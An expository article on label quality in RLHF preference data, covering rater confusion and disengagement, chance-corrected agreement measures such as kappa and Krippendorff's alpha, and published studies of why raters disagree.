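# Rater confusion, disengagement and label quality in human preference data

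## How preference labels are collected and how a rater can fail

Companies that build chatbots train them partly on people's judgments. A rater (some papers say annotator or labeller) reads a prompt and two or more of a language model's responses to it, then records which response is better. That record is a preference label. Developers use thousands of these labels to train the model toward the kind of response people choose. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

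Rating is slow, repetitive reading work. Some raters misunderstand the task, and some get tired and skim. Others read carefully but prefer the response that the developer did not want. Researchers use the term label noise for labels that do not reflect the judgment the developer meant to collect. These labels are hard to identify because most rating tasks have no answer key.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

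Developers turn to preferences when they have nothing firmer to check against. A maths answer or a piece of code can pass or fail a test. For the opposite case, Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of his course on RLHF, shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which two leading chatbots of early 2025 wrote to the same prompt. No test settles which poem is better, but a reader can still pick one. He adds that judging is far easier than writing, and that people can reliably say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. ("Reliably" is a generous word, as the agreement figures below suggest.)

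An early version of the whole process comes from OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, worked with GPT-2, a small model by present standards. They wanted it to continue stories in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. In its simplest form the process had four steps:

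1. GPT-2 produced four candidate responses to a prompt.
2. A rater picked the best of the four. Reading the prompt takes time, so a rater who has read it once may as well judge several responses.
3. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices. It was a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer that gives any response a single number, and training adjusted it so that the responses raters had picked tended to get the highest numbers.
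4. GPT-2 produced new responses, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted GPT-2 so that high-scoring responses became more likely.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the reward model scores responses in place of the raters. Ziegler and colleagues used at most 60,000 human labels to train a model, but the reinforcement learning used 2 million scored responses. Each score reflected whatever the reward model had learned from the labels, good or bad.

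They also subtracted a penalty when the model drifted from where it began. The full reward for a response y to a prompt x was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

where r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability of the response under the model in training, ρ(y|x) is its probability under the original GPT-2, and β sets how heavily the drift counts. Without the penalty, the model that was supposed to write cheerful stories ended up writing cheerful gibberish.

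For a choice between two responses, the standard link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it. Equal scores give a probability of one half. The rule that Ziegler and colleagues used for four responses reduces to this one when there are two.

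In an invented example, a student revising for an exam asks a chatbot for the chance of at least one double six in 24 throws of two dice. Response A correctly answers "About 49%" but shows no working. Response B clearly explains the right method (find the chance of no double six in 24 throws, then subtract it from one) but stops before the subtraction and answers 51%, which is the chance of no double six.

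Suppose the reward model currently scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that about 69 raters in 100 will choose A.

Training tries to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater chose A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the rater chose B, it is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. The label's effect on the two scores is proportional to one minus that probability, which is 0.31 for A and 0.69 for B, so the less expected choice has more than twice the effect, in the opposite direction. Over many labels on this pair alone, the gap between the scores would settle where the predicted probability of A matches the share of raters who choose A. The gap would be 0.8 if 69% choose A and about 2.2 if 90% do. Raters who choose at random pull the gap toward zero.

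### A rating task in 2026

Picking one response out of four is one of the simplest forms of the task. A more recent format became public in September 2026, when the technology news site 404 Media reported on Project Lily, an OpenAI programme in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. The report, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), drew on leaked instruction guides, internal chat channels and the rating system.

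A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and sees a real user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation and sometimes a summary of what the user has previously asked ChatGPT about. The contractor first writes down what they believe the user wants, then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT responses. The rating scale runs from one to seven, according to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*. One of the guides describes an excellent response as one that understands the user's intent, helps accurately, and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm".

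The rater has to combine all of that into one number, and the parts can conflict. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, the project does not grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes. A contractor who met the two dice answers would have to decide whether 51% is an obvious mistake. Someone who knows probability would probably say yes, but someone who doesn't might give B a six for its clear explanation without obviously breaking the rules.

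Ziegler and colleagues first asked raters to score single responses from 1 to 10, because a score can carry more information than a choice, but they later abandoned this method. Two good raters would often use the scale differently, with one scoring consistently higher than the other. Many scores clustered around values like 7 and 8, so a rater who entered those numbers without much thought could pass the quality filter. Scores also drifted over time as raters got used to the model's changing output. In the Lily format, a contractor rates several responses to the same prompt, which should reduce some of these problems. If a contractor gives one response a 6 and another a 4, the scores still show which one they preferred, even if both are generous.

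In other designs, raters compare the responses directly. Lambert describes a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale, used for early versions of Anthropic's Claude, that has no tie option, so the rater must favor one response. He says that in practice almost everyone reduces the answers to pairs of one chosen and one rejected response before training, and stores the ratings separately. If OpenAI does the same with Lily's scores, a 7 against a 2 becomes the same kind of label as a 5 against a 4, and the label leaves out the written critique.

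### Four causes of an unexpected label

Suppose the developer's guide puts a correct final answer above everything else. For the dice question, the developer then expects the rater to choose A, but the rater chooses B.

The rater may be confused, meaning they do not understand the task, the criteria or the responses well enough to judge. Perhaps the guide used the word "helpful" and the rater took it to mean "teaches well", so the wrong number at the end seemed irrelevant. This rater may have worked hard, and more effort would not have changed the label, though a clearer guide might have.

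Disengagement would look the same in the data. A disengaged rater could judge the pair but does not put in the effort. They might click at random, or choose B because it is longer and contains steps, without reading to the last line. Choosing B this way is satisficing, which means giving the first answer that seems acceptable instead of working out the best one. Raters who aren't lazy can also satisfice. With a long queue and little time, they may settle on a rule of thumb that works for most pairs but fails on this one.

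A rater can also make an honest error on a hard item. The rater understands the guide and is making an effort. They use a calculator to work out the chance of no double six as 0.51, but stop one step early, as response B did.

The rater may instead have read both answers, noticed the slip in B, and chosen B anyway because they think a student revising for an exam gets more from a nearly right method than from a bare number. Many teachers would agree. The label breaks the guide's rule but accurately records the rater's preference. Whether to count it as noise depends on whether the developer wanted raters to apply the guide or wanted to learn what people like.

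In all four cases the stored label is "B preferred to A", and the reward model's scores get the same push of 0.69. A format like Lily's gives the developer more information than the choice alone. The rater's summary of the user's aim can reveal that they misread the prompt. A critique that praises B's "correct answer" suggests the rater missed the error, but doesn't show whether they skimmed past it or made the same error themselves. A careless rater can also write a plausible sentence about clarity without reading much.

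Frustration, meaning annoyance or discouragement with the work, differs from these terms because it can affect a label only by changing what the rater does. An annoyed rater may stop trying, or may work as carefully as before. Tom's Hardware relays one Lily reviewer's complaint that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. Such guidelines could cause confusion, frustration or both, but the complaint alone is not evidence about the labels.

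Something close to the dice case happened in the summarisation experiments of Ziegler and colleagues. The researchers had not wanted a model that copied, but their best-trained model became what they called a "smart copier", lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. They liked a crude baseline, which copied the first three sentences, even better.

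The researchers offer two explanations for why raters preferred copied summaries. The first is that raters were following the instructions, which told them to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and when the researchers checked, 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries from the copying model were accurate, against 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. But the researchers think this cannot explain why copies beat human-written summaries by such a wide margin. They suspect that some raters only made the quick check of whether a summary was copied, and chose it if it was.

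That would be satisficing, which is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from which summaries won, not from watching raters work. The accuracy check also left out the human-written summaries, so a careful rater who put accuracy first might have made many of the same choices.

### Judging labels without an answer key

Although the dice question has a right answer, 49%, the question of which response is better has none until somebody decides how much a wrong number counts against a good explanation. A developer can settle this in advance in a few areas, but not for most of what people ask a chatbot to do. Lambert gives the example of a request to describe the ocean in lowercase letters only. The developer runs the prompt once with the lowercase rule and once without it, uses a short program to check for capitals, and marks the response that follows the rule as preferred,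 so no rater has to judge the responses.

A rater can often say whether a summary is accurate, grammatical, repetitive or missing important points. But Ziegler and colleagues asked raters to choose among four summaries that each had some defect, so the rater had to trade one defect against another. The researchers themselves found this hard to do consistently. Two of them picked the same response only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. A researcher and a hired rater agreed on 44% of the story continuations and 38% of the Reddit summaries.

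This makes it difficult to catch a bad rater. Someone who disagrees with a researcher on four items out of ten is doing no worse than another researcher would. To test raters without an answer key, Scale AI, which supplied them, had a small group of trusted raters label many items and kept those on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these test questions into the real work and filtered out freelancers who did badly on them. The test measures agreement with the trusted group on items clear enough for that group to agree about. It should catch people who click at random, but it seems much less informative about how a rater handles the hard items, where most of the disagreement is. When labels fed into training as they arrived, some of a poor rater's work could also reach the reward model before Scale removed that rater.

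Collecting more labels and averaging them reduces random errors, but it doesn't correct a misreading that most raters share. Ziegler and colleagues thought averaging left many of the practical difficulties unsolved, and suggested asking an easier question instead, such as what is wrong with a summary or how to correct it. Two raters may disagree about which problem is worst but still accept that the other has found a real one.

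A developer also can't check the labels by asking the same raters whether they like the finished model. Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "perilous" because a high score, which their copying model easily achieved, shows that the model has learned to please those raters but doesn't show whether they were judging what the researchers cared about.

Using different judges raises the question of whose judgment should count. Among the open problems Lambert lists are whether labels from paid workers apply to the people who use the product, and whether raters follow the instructions or their own values. He also notes that preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on how the question is framed. If so, even the same rater's answer on another day is not a fixed standard for judging the first.

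## Measuring how far raters agree

A developer without an answer key can give the same pair of responses to several raters and see how often they make the same choice. The simplest measure is raw agreement:

raw agreement = (items on which two raters gave the same label) / (items that both raters judged)

With more than two raters, researchers usually compare each pair who judged the same item and average the results. Raw agreement is easy to understand, but raters who ignore the text will still match some of the time. For example, two raters who choose between two responses by flipping a coin will agree about half the time.

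### Correcting for chance

In 1960 Jacob Cohen proposed subtracting the agreement that chance would produce and rescaling what is left. His statistic, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement two raters would reach if each kept their usual mix of answers but assigned them to items at random. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree exactly as often as chance predicts. It falls below zero if they agree less often than that.

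In an invented example, two raters judge the same 200 pairs and agree on 150 of them. Their raw agreement is 75%, but kappa depends on how often they choose the response that appears first:

| | Each rater chooses the first response 50% of the time | Each rater chooses the first response 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the first | 75 pairs | 135 pairs |
| Both choose the second | 75 pairs | 15 pairs |
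| They choose differently | 50 pairs | 50 pairs |
| Raw agreement | 75% | 75% |
| Chance agreement, p_e | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 |
| Kappa | 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.50 | 0.07 / 0.32 = 0.22 |

The two raters who favour the first response each chose the second one 40 times. They both chose it in only 15 cases, compared with 8 expected by chance, so most of their agreement comes from their shared habit of choosing the first response.

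Raters may favor the first response out of carelessness, since picking it takes the least reading. But careful raters would show the same pattern if the developer always put the stronger model's response first. Shuffling the order, as Ziegler and colleagues did in their final evaluations, rules out that second explanation. If raters then choose each position equally often, the agreement expected by chance (p_e) is 0.5, and kappa for a two-way choice is twice the raw agreement minus one. Raw agreement of 70% gives a kappa of 0.40, and 80% gives 0.60.

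Researchers interpret a low kappa on lopsided labels in different ways. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) treats it as a possible artefact, because kappa can be low even when raters agree on nearly everything, and reports raw agreement beside it. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) describes a case where the low value seems to reflect real disagreement. Three language models acting as raters answered "false" to one question almost every time, so they agreed often, but they disagreed about which few answers deserved a "true".

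Chance-corrected measures can give very different scores for the same answers. For *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) paid 46 contractors to grade search results. Where only 11.8% of the answers were "yes", kappa was 0.411, but Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.846. Estimated chance agreement is about 0.79 under kappa and about 0.21 under AC1, and both scores imply raw agreement of about 88%. Kappa seems the better warning for a developer who needs the rare "yes" answers to be right, while raw agreement is enough for one who only wants to know how many labels would change if someone else had done the work.

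*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* gives a kappa of 0.60 as one industry standard for good agreement and adds that many texts recommend 0.80. On evenly balanced two-way choices, these correspond to raw agreement of 80% and 90%, levels that preference data rarely reaches.

### Allowing for near misses

Ordinary kappa treats every mismatch as equally bad. On a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", one rater's "A slightly better" and another's "A much better" count as a failure to agree, just as opposite ends of the scale do. Quadratic-weighted kappa makes the penalty grow with the square of the distance:

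κ_w = 1 − (Σ w_ij O_ij) / (Σ w_ij E_ij), with w_ij = (i − j)²

O_ij is the share of items that one rater put in category i and the other in category j. E_ij is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. A disagreement between neighbouring categories has a penalty of 1, and one between the two ends of a five-point scale has a penalty of 16.

Suppose two raters each use all five points of a scale equally often and agree exactly on half the items. Ordinary kappa is (0.5 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or 0.375, however far apart they are on the other half. Weighted kappa also depends on that distance. If the penalty is the squared distance between ratings, chance would give an average penalty of 4. If the raters are always one point apart when they differ, the average penalty is 0.5 and weighted kappa is 0.875. If they are always two points apart, the average penalty is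 2 and weighted kappa falls to 0.50.

The choice of items also affects kappa. *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how well language models' answers respect human rights, reports a weighted kappa of 0.801 and raw agreement of 81.9% on 270 answers. Two people sorted the answers into aligned, partially aligned and misaligned, and they made sure that at least a third of the sample was misaligned. If nearly all the answers had been aligned, chance agreement would have been higher, and the same two people could have got a lower kappa even if they had rated just as carefully. They had also written the questions, which should have helped them agree.

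Cohen's kappa compares two particular raters, but in a large project dozens of people may each label a different part of the data. Krippendorff's alpha allows for this:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between labels on the same item. D_e is the average disagreement between two random labels from the whole dataset. The researcher decides what counts as disagreement. For unordered labels it is usually 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and for scores it can be the squared difference. Written out, with N labels in total and m_u labels on item u,

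D_o = (1/N) Σ_u [1/(m_u − 1)] Σ_{i≠j} δ(v_ui, v_uj)

D_e = [1/(N(N − 1))] Σ_{a≠b} δ(v_a, v_b)

where δ is the disagreement between two labels. The first formula runs over items with at least two labels, and the second over every two labels in the dataset, whichever items they came from. In the example of 200 pairs, D_o is 0.25 in both columns. D_e is about 0.50 for the balanced raters and 0.32 for those who favour the first response, so alpha comes out at 0.50 and 0.22, almost the same as kappa.

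*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) recommends alpha for crowdsourced data, where labels are missing and some raters do far more work than others. Fleiss's kappa is another option for more than two raters. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports it together with the average weighted kappa across all pairs of raters.

Low alpha values are also common outside chatbot work. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers 14 studies in which people labelled texts. Alpha was below 0.4 in half of the studies, averaging 0.28 in that half. For negative campaigning, alpha was 0.869 and people agreed 98.7% of the time, which implies that chance alone would have given about 90% agreement.

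### Agreement figures from preference data

The older and best-known papers on RLHF mostly give raw agreement. OpenAI researchers had raters choose among four options in 2019, then compare two summaries at a time for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports agreement among the roughly 40 contractors who ranked four to nine responses to each prompt for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's crowdworkers chatted with a model, chose the more helpful of two responses at each turn, and largely decided for themselves what "helpful" meant.

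The last column of the table is a rough conversion, not a figure from the papers. It assumes that raters chose every option equally often, and it treats the InstructGPT rankings as two-way choices.

| Work | Whose labels | Options | Raw agreement | Rough kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful stories, 2019 | Two researchers | 4 | 62% | 0.49 |
| Cheerful stories, 2019 | Two hired raters | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
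| Reddit summaries, 2019 | Two researchers | 4 | 61% | 0.48 |
| Reddit summaries, 2019 | Two hired raters | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| Summaries, 2020 | Two researchers | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| Summaries, 2020 | Two hired raters | 2 | 72% | 0.44 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Two raters who produced training data | 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Two raters who did not | 2 | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic dialogues, 2022 | A researcher and a crowdworker | 2 | 63% | 0.26 |

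The researchers' 60% or so on four-way choices looks much worse than the 73% of 2020, but most of that gap comes from the number of options. The rough kappas are almost the same. The hired raters of 2019 do stand out as worse. (There is some confusion about these figures. The main text of Ziegler and colleagues gives 38% and 46% as agreement between researchers and hired raters, while the appendix gives them as agreement among the hired raters, as in the table.)

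OpenAI used a screening test to choose the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data, but raters who had not taken the test agreed with each other more than the screened raters did. The test assessed sensitivity to different groups' preferences and skill at spotting harmful content, so there was perhaps no reason to expect it to raise agreement.

Anthropic's researchers described their 63% agreement with crowdworkers as poor. They had not removed workers for low agreement, and judged them mainly on the quality of their side of the conversation. They also suspected that the sample of about 320 comparisons was unrepresentative, because their reward model was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, possibly because training on many people's labels cancels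 out some individual mistakes.

Agreement depends on the difficulty of the pairs as well as on the raters. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries from the same model, and about 80% on the easiest, between a model's summary and a human-written one. Agreement could therefore fall as a model improves and its responses become more alike, even if the raters work equally well.

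Two larger datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, give a better measure of agreement because several people judged every pair. The public versions of both datasets contained only combined labels until Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) released the individual ones in *Diverging Preferences*. In MultiPref, 189 people recruited through the site Prolific judged 10,000 pairs, with four raters on each. They chose a response or a tie, and said whether their choice was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, about 1,000 workers from Scale AI judged 12,000 pairs, with three to five raters on each. Each rater scored both responses from 1 to 5 instead of comparing them directly, and the researchers took the difference in scores as the preference.

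Quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, so the average squared disagreement was 73% and 61% of what chance would produce. The datasets differ in their rater pools and prompts, so the gap doesn't show that separate scores work better than direct comparison. The usual public version of HelpSteer2 also leaves out the samples with high disagreement, which Zhang and colleagues put back, so kappa calculated on the public version should be higher.

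The same researchers counted diverging preferences, which are pairs where raters preferred opposite responses by more than a slight margin. These made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2, and the researchers attribute most of them to unclear prompts and differences in taste. Such percentages depend heavily on the number of raters. If every rater has an 82% chance of choosing the more popular response, two raters disagree on 30% of pairs, but a group of four has at least one disagreement on 55%. A higher kappa also doesn't guarantee fewer strong disagreements. HelpSteer2 has a higher kappa than MultiPref, but its raters significantly preferred opposite responses on 15% of pairs, compared with 11% in MultiPref.

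A test with the Chinese model Baichuan2 found far fewer direct contradictions. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) had a trained in-house group and an outside group from the general public judge whether the first response was better, the same or worse on 209 items. The groups gave the same answer on 70% of items and opposite answers on 4.5%, or about nine items. On the remaining quarter, one group preferred one response and the other called a tie. Counting only the better-or-worse judgments, the researchers report 77% the same and 6.5% opposite. Those figures don't add up to 100%, so the count must still include some items that one group called a tie.

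The Baichuan2 paper gives no chance-corrected figure. If all three answers were equally common, 70% agreement would mean a kappa of 0.55, but if both groups said "same" most of the time, kappa would be lower. The small number of opposite answers is still useful to know, because a reversed label damages a training set much more than a disagreement between a tie and a slight preference.

*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with written criteria, has the highest alpha among these preference datasets, at 0.701. It covers text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three PhD students wrote the criteria, each about a specific point, and labelled each pair of responses as A better, B better or equivalent on that point. But they discarded 23% of the samples because the criteria were too vague or too specific, and another 15% because they could not reach a consensus.

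The paper doesn't say whether alpha was calculated before or after that last step, and the difference could be large. Alpha can't cover only pairs on which all three students agreed, because it would then be 1. If it was calculated on the pairs that remained, if "no consensus" meant three different answers, and if each answer was equally common overall, then alpha for all the pairs with valid criteria would have been about 0.47. Explicit criteria may well help raters agree, but 0.701 also reflects a small team working on the same paper, and possibly the removal of the hardest cases.

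Other recent results are close to the older ones. In the search study by Schmidt and colleagues, annotators agreed on 72.1% of choices between two options, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.421. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% human agreement on 300 prompts, with ties allowed, and compares this with a more typical range of 60% to 75%.

### Two explanations of 70% agreement

Agreement of about 70% on two-way choices could mean that raters are often careless, or that they are all careful but have different preferences. Simple algebra shows that both explanations fit the figure equally well.

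Take carelessness first. Suppose every pair has a clearly better response, and any rater who reads properly will choose it. On a share c of the items, each rater doesn't read and flips a coin instead. Both raters read with probability (1 − c)², and then they always agree. Otherwise at least one of them is flipping a coin, so they agree half the time:

P(agree) = (1 − c)² + ½[1 − (1 − c)²] = ½ + ½(1 − c)²

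Setting this to 0.70 gives (1 − c)² = 0.40, so 1 − c = 0.632 and c = 0.368. The raters answer about 37% of the items without reading them. Half of those guesses are wrong, so about 18% of all the labels are wrong.

Now suppose that every rater reads everything, but people want different things. On each pair, a share q of the population prefers one response and 1 − q prefers the other. Two random raters agree if both belong to the larger group or both belong to the smaller one:

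P(agree) = q² + (1 − q)²

Setting this to 0.70 gives 2q² − 2q + 0.30 = 0, and the larger solution is q = (1 + √0.40)/2 = 0.816. The population splits about 82 to 18 on every pair, and no label is wrong.

Adding more raters would not separate these two cases, because the votes would follow the same pattern in both. A rater who guesses on 37% of the items chooses the better response 82% of the time, and a random member of the divided population chooses the more popular response 82% of the time. A reward model would also learn the same score gap from both sets of labels, ln(0.816/0.184), or about 1.5. The developer should still treat the cases differently, because a majority vote corrects the careless raters' mistakes but discards the preferences of nearly a fifth of the divided population.

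Real raters are less uniform than this, and the differences between them can sometimes be detected. If 37% of the raters guess on every item and the rest never do, overall agreement is still 70%, but the guessers match their colleagues only 50% of the time, while the careful raters match theirs 82% of the time. A developer could find the guessers by comparing individual raters' agreement rates, provided that the raters share enough items.

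The disagreement might instead be concentrated in certain pairs. Raters could all agree on 40% of the pairs and split evenly on the other 60%, which again gives 70% agreement overall. With four raters per pair, about 23% of pairs would then get two-against-two votes, compared with 14% if the population split 82 to 18 on every pair. The developer could use these votes to see which pairs are contested, but not whether people hold opposing views about them or see no difference and pick at random.

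Separating carelessness from taste takes other evidence, such as test questions, a second answer from the same rater, or a discussion between raters. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that its researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other. This suggests that much of their earlier disagreement came from things one of them had missed or weighed carelessly, since firm differences in taste should persist after discussion. But they were colleagues with a shared goal, and some may have given way without being persuaded.

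High agreement is also hard to interpret. In *TaP*, language models used as raters agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, well above the rate for human raters. The models may be better judges than people, or they may share biases. If every rater skimmed the two dice answers and chose B because it included working, their agreement on that pair would be 100%.

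## Why raters disagree on the same pair

An agreement rate of 70% doesn't show whether raters disagreed on the other 30% because they rushed or because their preferences differed. Researchers can learn more by reading the pairs that raters disagreed on, as Zhang and colleagues did for MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

### What the contested pairs have in common

The diverging pairs (39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2) include some on which only one rater had a significant preference. The researchers dropped a disputed pair only if nobody had more than a slight preference, so a pair counted as diverging if three raters slightly preferred A and a fourth significantly preferred B. In HelpSteer2, a one-point gap between the two responses' scores meant a slight preference, and a gap of two or more points meant a significant one.

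To find the causes, they read 100 of these pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to check whether they agreed on the causes. Kappa, counting only exact matches between two coders' sets of categories, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. A version of Krippendorff's alpha that counts overlapping sets as partial agreement was 0.68 and 0.62. Agreement was only moderate even though the coders had written the categories themselves, so the frequencies are approximate.

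| Class | Category | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
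| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or made-up facts in a response | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because disagreement on a pair can have several causes. MultiPref includes prompts from an Anthropic collection of harmful requests, which probably explains why refusals matter so much more there. Smaller gaps between the columns may be due to chance, because even with 100 pairs, a figure of 24% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17% to 33%.

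One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The first response was 356 words long and listed at least six factors to consider. The second said in 53 words that it depends on the person's preference. A rater who imagines an anxious shopper may want the list, while one who expects a quick answer may find it tiresome. The coders classified this pair under verbosity.

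Raters can disagree on a pair because the prompt is ambiguous. In HelpSteer2, one user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is database software). One response introduced itself in prose as a server designed to be robust and scalable. The other printed the line a database terminal shows when it is ready for a command, then asked "Now what?" The user hadn't said whether the model should play a character or imitate a machine, so the coders attributed the disagreement to the prompt.

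A rater who has never used a database might mistake the terminal line for a glitch and choose the first response for that reason. That rater is confused, but the pair would still be categorized under unclear prompts.

### From visible differences to raters' reasons

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from "individual predilections", not rater error. They say that factors such as complexity, verbosity and unclear prompts influenced more than 75% of the disagreements, but their coding does not support a conclusion this strong. The conclusion matters for training because standard reward models score pairs on which raters disagree almost as decisively as pairs on which they agree.

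The coders saw the responses and the labels but did not watch the raters work. Their list has a category for errors in the responses but none for errors by the raters, so they could not have recorded rater error even where it caused the disagreement. Suppose one rater reads both necklace answers and prefers the short one, while another skims them and picks the long one because it looks thorough. The coders would see a large difference in length and record verbosity, even though only the first rater's label reflects a taste.

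Skimming alone can't explain the disagreement, though, because if every rater skimmed and picked the longer answer, they would all agree. Raters who choose the shorter answer have often read enough to decide that the extra words add nothing. A mix of skimmers and careful readers therefore explains disagreements over verbosity about as well as differences in taste among careful readers do.

The study also lacks a comparison group. Two chatbot responses to the same prompt almost always differ in length or layout, even when raters agree on which is better. If the coders had also read a sample of pairs that raters agreed on and found a comparable difference in length in 40% of them, a figure of 38% for the contested pairs would be little evidence that length differences cause disagreement.

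The number of diverging pairs doesn't rule out carelessness either. Ignoring ties and strength of preference, if every MultiPref pair had a clearly better response and each of the four raters clicked at random on about 23% of pairs, the raters would disagree on 39% of them. MultiPref allows a partial check because, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), two of the four raters on each pair had a graduate degree in the relevant field and two were ordinary crowdworkers. If missed errors cause much of the disagreement, the two experts should agree with each other more often than the two crowdworkers do, especially on technical prompts.

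Raters' own explanations suggest different reasons from the coders' categories. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), raters compared responses and wrote down their reasons, and a language model sorted those reasons by topic. Stylistic factors came up in 5.9% of cases, and factors close to the project's own criteria in 90.1%. The researchers think this shows that their guidance to focus on substance worked. But a rater who knows the guidance may choose a response for its tidy list and still write that it was "more helpful". The figures also cover all comparisons, not just those where raters disagreed, and the 5.9% excludes verbosity, which the researchers counted as one of their own criteria.

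A record of how long each rater spent on a pair, and how long they had been working, would help distinguish differences in taste from skimming. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that preference datasets often have timestamps but usually lack time on task, breaks and workload. They propose that stressful work may shift many raters' choices in the same direction, but they have no data on whether it does. If it does, studies of disagreement would mostly miss the shift, since raters under the same strain would tend to agree.

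### Letting raters find their own mistakes

Another approach is to ask raters to review their earlier answers. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tried this on language inference, where a rater decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. Four raters labelled 500 items that had divided earlier raters, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without being told who wrote it. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

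In one item, the first sentence says a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the second says preprints can cost as much as $5. Two of the four raters answered "neither", because the first sentence gives no upper limit. A third thought the second sentence followed from the first, and the fourth thought it contradicted the first. The last two later rejected their own explanations, leaving "neither" as the only answer.

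Raters later rejected at least one of their own labels on 37.6% of the items. Removing the explanations that their writers no longer accepted raised agreement (alpha) from 0.35 to 0.50. Much of the variation remained, as the average number of different labels per item fell only from 1.76 to 1.50. Errors and legitimate differences were both common and often occurred on the same item.

The 37.6% figure doesn't carry over to preference data, because language inference has firmer rules than choosing a better chatbot answer and the researchers picked items with a history of disagreement. Some raters may also have changed their minds because a colleague's explanation persuaded them, which is not quite the same as noticing their own mistake. But a developer could use the method to find out whether the person who chose the long necklace answer stands by that choice. It is slow, taking each rater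 about 41 hours for 500 items, or five minutes an item.

### The same pairs in two formats

Raters may also disagree because of how the developer asks the question. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) collected labels in two formats for the same 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's 2022 dialogues, half from the "helpful" part and half from the "harmless" part. The raters were 33 computer science graduate students with an hour of training. In one format, they saw a single response and rated its quality from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses and either chose one as a little or much better, or chose neither. The same two students judged each item in both formats, at different times and in a different order.

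The researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined. In one dialogue, a user insists on learning how to steal a car. One response says this is illegal and dangerous, and suggests Uber or Lyft. The other says the law exists for a reason. Students who took quality to mean helpfulness would probably prefer the first, while students who wanted a firm refusal might choose the second. If students rated the responses separately, the two could easily get the same score.

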